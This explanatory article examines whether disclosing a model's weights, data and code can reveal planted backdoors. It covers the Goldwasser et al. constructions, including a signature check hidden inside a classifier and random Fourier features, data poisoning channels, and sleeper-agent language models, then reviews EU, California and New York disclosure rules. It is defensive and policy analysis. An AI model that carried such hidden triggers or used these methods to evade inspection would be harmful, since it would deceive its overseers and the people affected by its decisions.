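# What disclosing an AI model's weights, data and code can prove about hidden behavior

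## Hidden behavior in AI models and what inspectors can see

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is behavior that somebody deliberately planted and that appears only on inputs the planter can recognize or produce. On all other inputs, the model does what its owner expects. Backdoors matter for AI regulation because many rules rely on disclosure. Developers must publish documentation, report test results, describe the training data or, for a few inspectors, hand over the model itself, on the expectation that a careful reader would notice a serious problem. Cryptographers have proved that for some models, no inspector with a realistic amount of computing power would notice a backdoor. An inspector here is anyone who examines a model for hidden behavior, such as a regulator, auditor, customer or researcher.

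### How a model comes about

The standard example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A hypothetical bank wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank hires a provider, called Snoogle in the paper, to build the classifier, and Snoogle may not be honest.

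Snoogle starts with training data and training code. The training data are the examples the classifier learns from, perhaps a hundred thousand past applications, each with the decision the bank regards as correct. The training code is the program that does the learning. It defines the structure of a neural network (layers of connected simple computing units) and the rule for improving it. The weights are numbers that give the strengths of those connections, perhaps a few thousand in a small classifier and many billions in a large language model.

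Training also needs random numbers, which the code uses to set the network's initial weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that networks without this initial randomness tend to get stuck in poor configurations. The code then runs a batch of applications through the network, compares the outputs with the correct decisions, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the improvement levels off and training ends. The finished model consists of the network's layout and its final weights.

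Anyone who repeats the training run with the same data, code and random numbers should get the same weights, apart from small differences between machines. Different random numbers produce different weights, but the new classifier may work just as well and be just as free of hidden behavior. So the bank has no single correct list of weights to compare with Snoogle's.

### Backdoors, triggers and keys

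The bank will want to test the classifier on applications it kept back from Snoogle, counting how often the classifier decides them correctly. Snoogle would find this result hard to fake, so the bank learns about the classifier's accuracy, but it learns very little about particular inputs that rarely occur. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how Snoogle could exploit this by building the classifier so that a tiny change to any application produces an approval, then selling a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which change to make. For example, Snoogle might advise a customer whom the bank would refuse $20,000 to request $20,013.47 instead.

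The doctored application is a trigger, an input (or a feature of an input) that activates the backdoor. The backdoor key is the secret that lets Snoogle work out the right change for any application. In simple backdoors, the trigger and the key are nearly the same. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output a label the attacker chose. Anyone who knows about the square can presumably paste it into another picture. In its glossary entry for "trojan", a common synonym for backdoor, NIST adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since a frequent one would hurt the model's performance and make users suspicious.

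The condition that makes an input a trigger can be much more complex than a fixed mark. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, mentions sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. Someone who plants a backdoor with such a condition can produce a new trigger each time a defender blocks one. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent when training has made it behave well until a trigger appears and differently from then on.

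Not every strange output comes from a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, and an input containing a backdoor trigger often fits that description too. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit errors that honest training leaves behind, and anyone with enough skill can look for them. Using a backdoor requires the key, or at least a leaked trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor even where honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples. One of their backdoors also needs a much smaller alteration than natural adversarial examples do. For an input of *d* numbers, the backdoor takes a change of only about *d*^ε, where ε is a small positive number, while natural adversarial examples take a change on the order of √*d*. With *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are roughly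 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's outputs, such as a role-play that leads a chatbot to give instructions it would normally refuse. It doesn't require anyone to have prepared the model beforehand.

A lot of bad behavior is unintended. If the bank's old decisions were harsher on one neighborhood, the classifier will probably be harsher on it too. Whether a behavior counts as a backdoor depends on somebody's intent, which the weights don't show. An inspector who finds that the classifier approves odd applications may still need logs, emails or the key itself to show that a person put that behavior there.

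### How a backdoor gets in, and who controls the way

Someone can plant hidden behavior in a model through its data, code, random numbers or weights. NIST's list of attacker capabilities is similar, but it includes the random number generator in the source code.

| Channel | What the planter changes | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples, or the correct answers attached to them | Outsiders whose web pages a developer collects; data suppliers; employees; the developer |
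| Training code | The learning procedure, or a software library that it uses | Authors of libraries; contractors; employees; the developer |
| Random numbers | The starting weights and other chance elements of training | Whoever runs the training or supplies the generator |
| Weights | The finished numbers, directly | Suppliers of ready-made models; employees with access to the files; the developer |

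Planting a backdoor through the training data alone is called poisoning, although NIST uses the word more broadly. Poisoning is usually the only channel open to an outsider, who publishes something on the internet and waits for a developer to collect it. Suppliers have more access, because many organizations now start from a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. A developer can use every channel in the table.

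Disclosure duties tend to fall on the developer, but a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data can answer every question truthfully and still deliver a backdoored model. If the developer planted the backdoor, they can leave it out of their answers.

The bank might try to close these channels by supplying the data, prescribing the code, and making Snoogle prove that it ran exactly that code on that data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain simple networks, Snoogle could still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. That is why the random numbers have their own row.

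Two of the routes Kaneko lists are available only when the model is in use: a secret that arrives with the input, and an outside service that the model queries. An inspector who received only the weights could not examine the outside service, because the part that makes the decision runs on someone else's server.

### Black-box and white-box access

An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An inspector with white-box access has the full description of the model, including every weight. Quanta Magazine links each kind of access to a different reason a bank might hire a firm like Snoogle. A bank without machine-learning experts would hand over its data, let the provider design the model and judge the result by trying it out, which takes only black-box access. A bank that has the experts but lacks the computers would specify the design and examine the weights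 on delivery, which takes white-box access.

A white-box inspector can check everything a black-box inspector can, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. It is less obvious how much the extra access helps in practice, because a list of weights doesn't show what each number does. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that black-box inspection can fail for any classifier, and that white-box inspection can fail for some networks with a single hidden layer, even when the inspector also has the training data.

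NIST uses the same two words to describe how much an attacker knows, which can mislead readers. In its vocabulary, a "black-box attack" is one by somebody who can at most query the model, whatever access an inspector has.

### Efficient inspectors and hardness assumptions

The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues apply to inspectors limited to efficient methods, since an inspector with unlimited time could try every possible key. Cryptographers call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. If the model doubles in size, for example, the work may grow fourfold or eightfold. Trying every key is not efficient, because each additional bit in the key doubles the work, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the more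 demanding case in which even unlimited computing would give the inspector almost no advantage.

There may be a shortcut that avoids trying every key. Cryptographers cannot prove that there is none, so they assume it, and they call such a belief a hardness assumption. Factoring is the best-known example. A computer multiplies two 135-digit prime numbers in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from the product takes far longer. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis found in September with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 graphics processors running continuously for that time. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this imbalance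 and typically uses numbers more than twice as long.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Confidence that it is comes from decades of failed attempts to find a fast method, and events in 2026 have shaken that confidence. In November, AI agents made attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, though keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised assuming that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA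 Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced have a limited effect on backdoors. The black-box construction works with essentially any digital signature scheme, so a planter can avoid relying on factoring. The main white-box construction relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The announced weaknesses do not extend to the new encryption standards, several of which use lattices. Anthropic's models had separately produced results on lattices, which cryptographers reviewed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). These results include a new quantum attack on lattices with special structure, but no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream system. They strengthen the case for using lattices without such structure, which the backdoor proof depends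 on. If problems on those lattices turned out not to be hard, the proof would fail, and inspectors might gain a way to find the backdoor.

### Proving presence and proving absence

Suppose the bank finds an application that the classifier denies at $20,000 and approves at $20,013.47, with nothing else changed. The bank can show the pair to a regulator or a court, and anyone with access to the classifier can repeat the test. The second application may be triggering a backdoor, but a single flipped decision might also be an ordinary adversarial example. The proof becomes firm once the same method of altering applications works repeatedly on cases the bank chooses.

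Even then, the bank may know less than it would like. Kaneko distinguishes four tasks: detecting that a backdoor is present, eliciting a single trigger, reconstructing the whole trigger condition, and removing the behavior. An inspector can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest.

Testing alone cannot prove that a model has no hidden behavior unless it covers every possible input. Suppose the bank tests the model on *N* randomly chosen applications and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all applications triggered the hidden behavior, the chance of *N* clean results would be (1 − *p*)^*N*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any share above about 0.03 percent. That is useful for ordinary errors. But if an application is a trigger only when its fields contain a 128-bit code that matches the rest of the application, *p* is about 3 × 10^-39, and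 a billion random tests would have about a 3 × 10^-30 chance of finding a trigger. Better-designed tests may find a carelessly hidden trigger, but testing every possible input would take about 1.6 × 10^60 tests for an application of just 200 bits.

Random tests also can't show how often a backdoor will be used, however many are run. The share *p* measures how often triggers appear in applications that arrive by chance, but Snoogle's customers buy a trigger and submit it deliberately when they want the loan. A backdoor that random testing would almost never find can still work for every customer who buys a trigger.

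Proving that a model has no hidden behavior would require an argument that covers all inputs at once, based on the weights or on how the model was made. Without one, how much the bank can conclude from finding nothing depends on how likely its methods were to find a backdoor if there was one. If the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 percent and then applies a method that catches nine backdoors in ten and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. But if Snoogle used a kind of backdoor that the method cannot tell from honest training, the same result leaves the chance at 1 percent.

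## What disclosure rules require and what they are for

How much a clean result tells the bank depends partly on what the inspector could examine, and the law now largely determines that. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. California has two disclosure statutes in force, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Nearly all of these rules require only descriptions and summaries. Only European authorities can demand the weights, code or full training data, and the Act limits when they can.

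### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and another for AI systems that do sensitive jobs, such as scoring borrowers. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets four duties for every provider, meaning a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market. The provider must write technical documentation and give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

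*Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists what the documentation for authorities must contain. It covers the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the design of the training process and the computing power used. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. It must describe its measures for detecting unsuitable data sources, which is the closest the annex comes to addressing data poisoning. The list does not include the weights, the data, the training code or the random numbers. Companies that build on the model receive less information. *Annex XII*, also on the European Commission's site, requires the provider to tell them the type and origin of the data and how it was curated, but not how much there was.

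The training summary is public. The Commission published a template for it on July 24, 2025 (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data*, 2025). For text collected from the web, most providers need to list only the top 10 percent of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each.

The Act places further duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, assumed that this would cover 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires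 these providers to test their models, including with adversarial inputs, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. It does not mention backdoors or poisoning.

These duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts but left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 in force.

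### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other providers have to show it some other way.

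The safety part, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to send the AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. The report describes the training method and data in general terms and gives all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The public may get a shortened version, without commercially sensitive material, if the company considers publication necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

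The Code gives outside evaluators more access to the model. When a test calls for it, they get activations (the internal values a model computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how the output would respond to small changes in the weights or the input). They may also get relevant training data and a version of the model with fewer safeguards. This goes well beyond black-box access, but the Code doesn't guarantee them a copy of the weights.

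The EU's rules for general-purpose models address deliberate tampering with training in the Code. It suggests reviewing training data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering" as one way to gather information about risks. Its security appendix asks companies to reduce the risk of sabotage by checking training data for tampering. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior management, but the company does the checking, so a manager who planted a backdoor might also be in charge of looking for it.

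A model is also exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes much less sense for sabotage, because a backdoor in a weaker model can still do damage wherever people use that model.

Another provision of the Code would be hard to satisfy if the model had a backdoor. It requires testers to be as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it. For ordinary misuse, testing teams can try to meet this requirement by hiring good people and giving them time. But testers without the backdoor key can't match someone who has it.

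### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* (European Commission edition), the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* (same edition) lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers face fines if they refuse access or supply incomplete or misleading information.

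Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, the Commission can ask for source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Its access may include everything the provider's own employees have, and it can order the provider to switch off logging that would record the inspectors' actions.

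Access to the hosting infrastructure lets inspectors check that they are testing the same model that customers use. Inspectors who work through an ordinary interface have to trust the provider on this. With access, they can also see whether the model calls an outside service, which they could not tell from the weights alone.

The regulation's list does not include training data or random numbers. The Commission could probably obtain the data, either by claiming employee-level access or by requesting it as additional information. The random numbers may be harder to get because none of these rules requires a provider to record them, and a provider asked for them a year after training may not have kept them.

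### Poisoning in the rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act would cover Snoogle's loan classifier, even though it is not a general-purpose model, because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act's most direct provision on planted behavior is *Article 15*. The European Commission's text of the article requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the ready-made components used in training (model poisoning).

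Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 15*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

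Article 15's wording also fits an outside attacker better than a dishonest provider. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and Snoogle is not a third party to its own classifier. A regulator could argue that the customers who buy triggers are third parties, and that Snoogle has therefore sold a system they can attack. That seems reasonable, but the regulator would first have to know about the triggers.

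National authorities will be able to obtain a high-risk system's documentation, data sets and source code, according to *EU AI Act Annex IV*, a guide for software developers. Under Article 74 of the Act, they can get the code only after they have exhausted the tests and audits they can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

### California and New York

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data sets used to train it, but not the data sets themselves. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, and any cleaning or other processing. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022,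 including free ones. xAI challenged it in federal court in December 2025, arguing that even a summary would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

California's other statute, SB 53, covers the risks of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

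The framework required by SB 53 must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders. The developer must report such a modification as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A backdoor that management ordered would presumably count as an authorized modification.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version, amended to align with SB 53, on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on risk management and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add rules, so the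 duties may become more detailed (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). None of the three state laws requires a developer to hand over weights, full training data, code or random numbers, and none lists backdoors or data poisoning among the subjects a developer must address.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order could not cancel those laws by itself, which would take Congress or a court, and New York completed the RAISE Act three months later.

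### Who receives what

| Material | Public | Companies building on the model | Regulators | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of training data | EU training summary; AB 2013 summary | Type, origin and curation (Annex XII) | The same, plus amount and selection (Annex XI) | Included where a test needs it (Code) |
| Full training data | No | No | EU national authorities, for high-risk systems from December 2027; for general-purpose models, only on a specific Commission request | Relevant parts, where a test needs them (Code) |
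| Test results | Summaries (Code, SB 53, RAISE Act) | Enough to understand capabilities and limits (Article 53) | Full results and samples (Code) | Earlier results, where useful (Code) |
| Weights | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses | Commission, on request (Article 92) | Activations and gradients, but no promise of the weights (Code) |
| Code | No | No | Commission, on request (Article 92); EU national authorities, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No |
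| Random numbers | No | No | Not listed; perhaps on a specific Commission request | No |

A model's customers often have the most at stake if it has a backdoor, but the rules give them little more information than the public gets. The bank could ask for more in its contract with Snoogle, but it couldn't rely on these laws to get it.

### Developers who publish their weights

The AI Act exempts some developers who publish their model's weights from providing documentation to authorities and to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must also publish the architecture and information on using the model, and release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

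The Act keeps the summary requirement because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, according to Recital 104, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act. The same is true of the training process, but the exemption still covers that information. A company that downloads such a model has white-box access, which it would rarely have to a commercial model. But it may know less about how the developer trained the model, because Annex XII no longer guarantees the basic description. An inspector worried about a backdoor could examine the released weights but would still lack that description, which would at least show where to start asking about the model's origin.

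The Code's security duties also stop once a company publishes a model's weights. The company can no longer prevent copying, so most of those duties would have no purpose. The duty to check training data for tampering would still apply before release, unless the model is weaker than one already public. In the United States, neither California statute exempts open-weight developers. New York exempts some academic institutions, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

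### The case for disclosure

People defend these rules mostly for reasons other than finding backdoors. The first is accountability. Lawfare argues that regulators cannot tell whether a company is meeting its duties without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them. The official case for the RAISE Act, which Davis Polk quotes, is "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols." Once a company has published its safety plan, others can hold it to that plan, and if harm occurs, investigators can compare the plan with what happened.

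This works less well for harm that stays hidden for years. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or from the end of the conduct if it continues, and its own investigative steps can restart that period. Suppose that in 2027 a provider gives a misleading answer about its training, and the backdoor is discovered in 2034. The Commission could no longer impose a fine unless it had already begun asking questions or could show that the conduct had continued.

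Disclosure may also deter wrongdoing. Under the AI Act, fines for most breaches by providers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Snoogle expected to earn €2 million from selling triggers and to pay €15 million if caught, the expected fine would exceed the profit once the chance of being caught rose above about 13 percent. If the backdoor is well hidden, inspecting the classifier may add almost nothing to that chance. The risk would come mainly from employees who talk, emails that surface, and customers who get caught with suspicious applications. This is a good reason to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does so by law, and signatories of the Code undertake not to punish them.

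Copyright is a separate purpose, and probably the main one behind the public summaries. Authors and publishers want to know whether developers trained on their work, so they can license it or sue. Under the AI Act's Recital 107, the summary should therefore be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. A publisher can learn a lot from the name of a data collection, but an inspector looking for a few hundred altered documents inside it would need much more.

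The Code also supports outside research, because a company's own testers share its assumptions and may share its incentives. It asks companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. More people trying different methods should find more problems, including poorly hidden backdoors.

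### Secrecy as a defense

Companies object, with some justification, that disclosure helps attackers. Someone with a model's weights can calculate adversarial examples directly, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Code warns that giving evaluators deeper access can create security risks, and SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Supporters of openness answer with a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, and an army can change a key much more easily than it can replace the system. A public design also attracts experts who look for flaws and report them. By the same reasoning, a model that is safe only while nobody knows its training data or its filters will stop being safe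 after one leak.

Ordinary software shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. A trusted contributor had planted it, hiding part of it in files that looked like test data. Freund became suspicious when remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Because the software was open, he could trace the delay to its cause within days. But the compromised version had been public for about a month without anyone finding the backdoor by reading the code, and a model's weights are much harder to read than code.

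Kerckhoffs's principle can also help the person who plants a backdoor. In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor stays hidden even if everybody knows the method, because the key is secret. Disclosure works against a planter who relies on nobody looking, such as one who has left a thousand pictures with the same white square in the training data, but it is less effective against one who relies on a secret key.

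### What compliance establishes

None of these rules requires proof that a model contains no planted behavior. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against poisoning. A company following the Code must decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable and justify that decision to the AI Office. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a plan and follow it. The Code comes closest to requiring proof when it lists, as an optional safety measure, techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behavior, but it does not name any technique that would provide them.

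Suppose it is 2028 and Snoogle has completed all the paperwork the AI Act requires, declaring the classifier's accuracy, documenting the training data and describing its defenses against poisoning. The authority has examined the data sets and found nothing wrong. All of these documents could be the same whether Snoogle drew the classifier's starting weights at random or chose them using a backdoor key.

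## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

A finished classifier with a backdoor could look the same to an efficient inspector as one without. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this with two main constructions. The first works for any classifier but defeats only black-box inspectors. The second also defeats white-box inspectors, but it works only for simple networks.

### What "undetectable" means

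The definition uses three algorithms. Train, which trains without a backdoor, takes the training data and returns a classifier. Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier *h* and a backdoor key. Activate takes the key and an input *x*, and returns a trigger *x*′ within a fixed distance of *x*. The trigger reverses the classifier's decision, so *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*), where +1 means "approve" and −1 means "deny". If the model outputs a score between −1 and 1, whoever runs Activate can choose which end to push the score toward.

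A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Cryptographers define this precisely with a guessing game. Somebody flips a coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting classifier to the inspector, who guesses how the coin fell. Random guessing succeeds half the time, and no polynomial-time inspector may beat that by more than a negligible margin, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. Here *n* is the security parameter, such as the length of the key, which the planter can raise to hide the backdoor better.

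Honest training gives different weights when the random numbers differ, so the game compares a population of honestly trained classifiers with a population of backdoored ones. An inspector can win only by finding a trace that is common in one population and rare in the other. Lower accuracy would be such a trace, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs.

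The definition also requires a specific honest training procedure, Train, for comparison. If the bank has no experts and lets Snoogle design the training, nobody has specified Train, and the inspector is worse off than in the game.

The game has a black-box and a white-box version. In the black-box version, the inspector can choose each input after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the inspector sees only summary statistics such as the average error. A regulator who receives a table of test results is in roughly that position.

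### A signature check inside the model

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which let people confirm who produced a message. The signer generates a secret signing key, which produces a signature for a given message, and a verification key, which lets anyone check that signature. Without the signing key, no efficient method can produce a valid signature on a new message, even for someone who has seen signatures on many messages they chose. Phones use signatures to check software updates. A phone contains the manufacturer's verification key but not the signing key, so a thief who takes the phone apart still can't sign a fake update.

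Goldwasser and colleagues show why signatures help by starting with a simpler backdoor, which is triggered when the input meets an arithmetic condition called a checksum. A random input meets the condition with probability 2^-*n*, so tests will almost never trigger the backdoor by accident. But the model has to contain the condition, so anyone who reads the model can learn it and make triggers. Someone who collects enough triggers can do the same. Signatures remove this weakness because the model needs only the verification key, not the signing key used to make triggers.

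In the signature version, Backdoor keeps the original classifier unchanged and adds a verification step beside it. The combined model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the planter encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. The backdoor key is the signing key, and Activate uses it to write a valid signature into the input.

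The backdoored model and the original give identical answers on every input without a valid signature, so an inspector can see a difference only by submitting an input with a forged signature. Any efficient way to detect this backdoor through testing would therefore also be an efficient way to forge signatures. This holds however the inspector picks the tests, whether by random sampling, searches for adversarial examples or methods nobody has invented yet.

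The proof requires the input to be longer than the signature it carries. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces signatures of 512 bits. There are only 10,000 amounts from $20,000.00 to $20,099.99, which is about 13 bits, and the bank could test them all. A short loan form with a few fixed fields is therefore poorly suited to this backdoor, unless it also accepts free text or scanned documents. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing the last bit of fewer than one in 200 of them could hold the signature.

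The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is enough for secure signatures to exist, and it is a weak assumption because most of modern cryptography would fail without it. A particular signature scheme can still break. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. Snoogle could not replace the verification key inside a classifier that the bank already holds. If somebody broke the scheme, an inspector who had kept the weights and could find the verification key in them could forge a signature and produce a trigger. An inspector may therefore learn more from an archived model in ten years than was possible on delivery.

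### What clean tests can show

If the bank runs a million ordinary applications through the classifier and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the classifier misbehaves on at most about 3 in a million ordinary applications. At 50,000 applications a year, that is at most about one bad decision every seven years. This is good evidence against accidental faults, but the limit doesn't cover applications from customers who have bought a trigger.

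The bank might then stop sampling and try to guess the secret. At a billion guesses a second, it would make about 3.2 × 10^18 guesses in a century, or roughly 2^61. If the secret has 128 bits, the chance that one of those guesses is right is about 2^-67, or roughly one in 10^20. A million machines working at the same speed would raise the chance to only about one in 10^14. Actual guessing would be much slower, because running a large model once takes much longer than a billionth of a second.

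A classifier without a backdoor would have passed all of these tests too, so the clean results don't change the bank's estimate of the chance of such a backdoor.

Undetectability also limits what anyone can certify about a model. A regulator might want a certificate that no small change to an application can flip the decision. Suppose honest training always produced classifiers with this property, and a laboratory had an efficient test that never certified a classifier without it. The test would have to reject every backdoored classifier, because a small change to an application can trigger the backdoor and flip the decision. But if the backdoor is undetectable at the laboratory's level of access, the test would also reject almost all honestly trained classifiers, even though they have the property.

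### Catching one trigger

The signature backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable. Even if the bank catches a thousand of Snoogle's customers and obtains both the original and the doctored version of each application, it can't doctor another one. Each signature is valid for only one message, and seeing a thousand signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. A customer who bought a trigger and then corrected the income on the form might even find that the trigger no longer worked.

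The formal definition compares someone who has only the backdoored model with someone who can also request triggers for as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person is at most negligibly better than the first at making new triggers. This comparison is necessary because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which either person might find without using the backdoor.

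This makes it harder for the bank to prove its case, because it can't repeat the alteration on an application that a judge picks. It can only present the applications it has caught, and it may need many of them, since a single one could easily be explained away.

### Random Fourier features

The white-box construction concerns a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It gives a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify inputs by measuring how similar they are to one another. The result is a network with a single hidden layer:

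*h*(*x*) = sgn( *w*₁ cos(2π(⟨*g*₁, *x*⟩ + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(⟨*g*ₘ, *x*⟩ + *b*ₘ)) )

Here *x* is the application, written as a list of *d* numbers. Each *g*ᵢ is a list of *d* random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number *b*ᵢ, chosen at random between 0 and 1, shifts the cosine wave sideways. Each cosine is one "feature" of the application. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the total, where plus means "approve" and minus means "deny".

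Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The lists *g*ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ keep their initial random values, so most of the numbers in the finished model are random. For example, a network with 1,200 features and inputs of 64 numbers has 76,800 random entries in its lists and only 1,200 trained weights. A white-box inspector can see all of these numbers, but the random ones should look like noise.

### A hidden period in the random numbers

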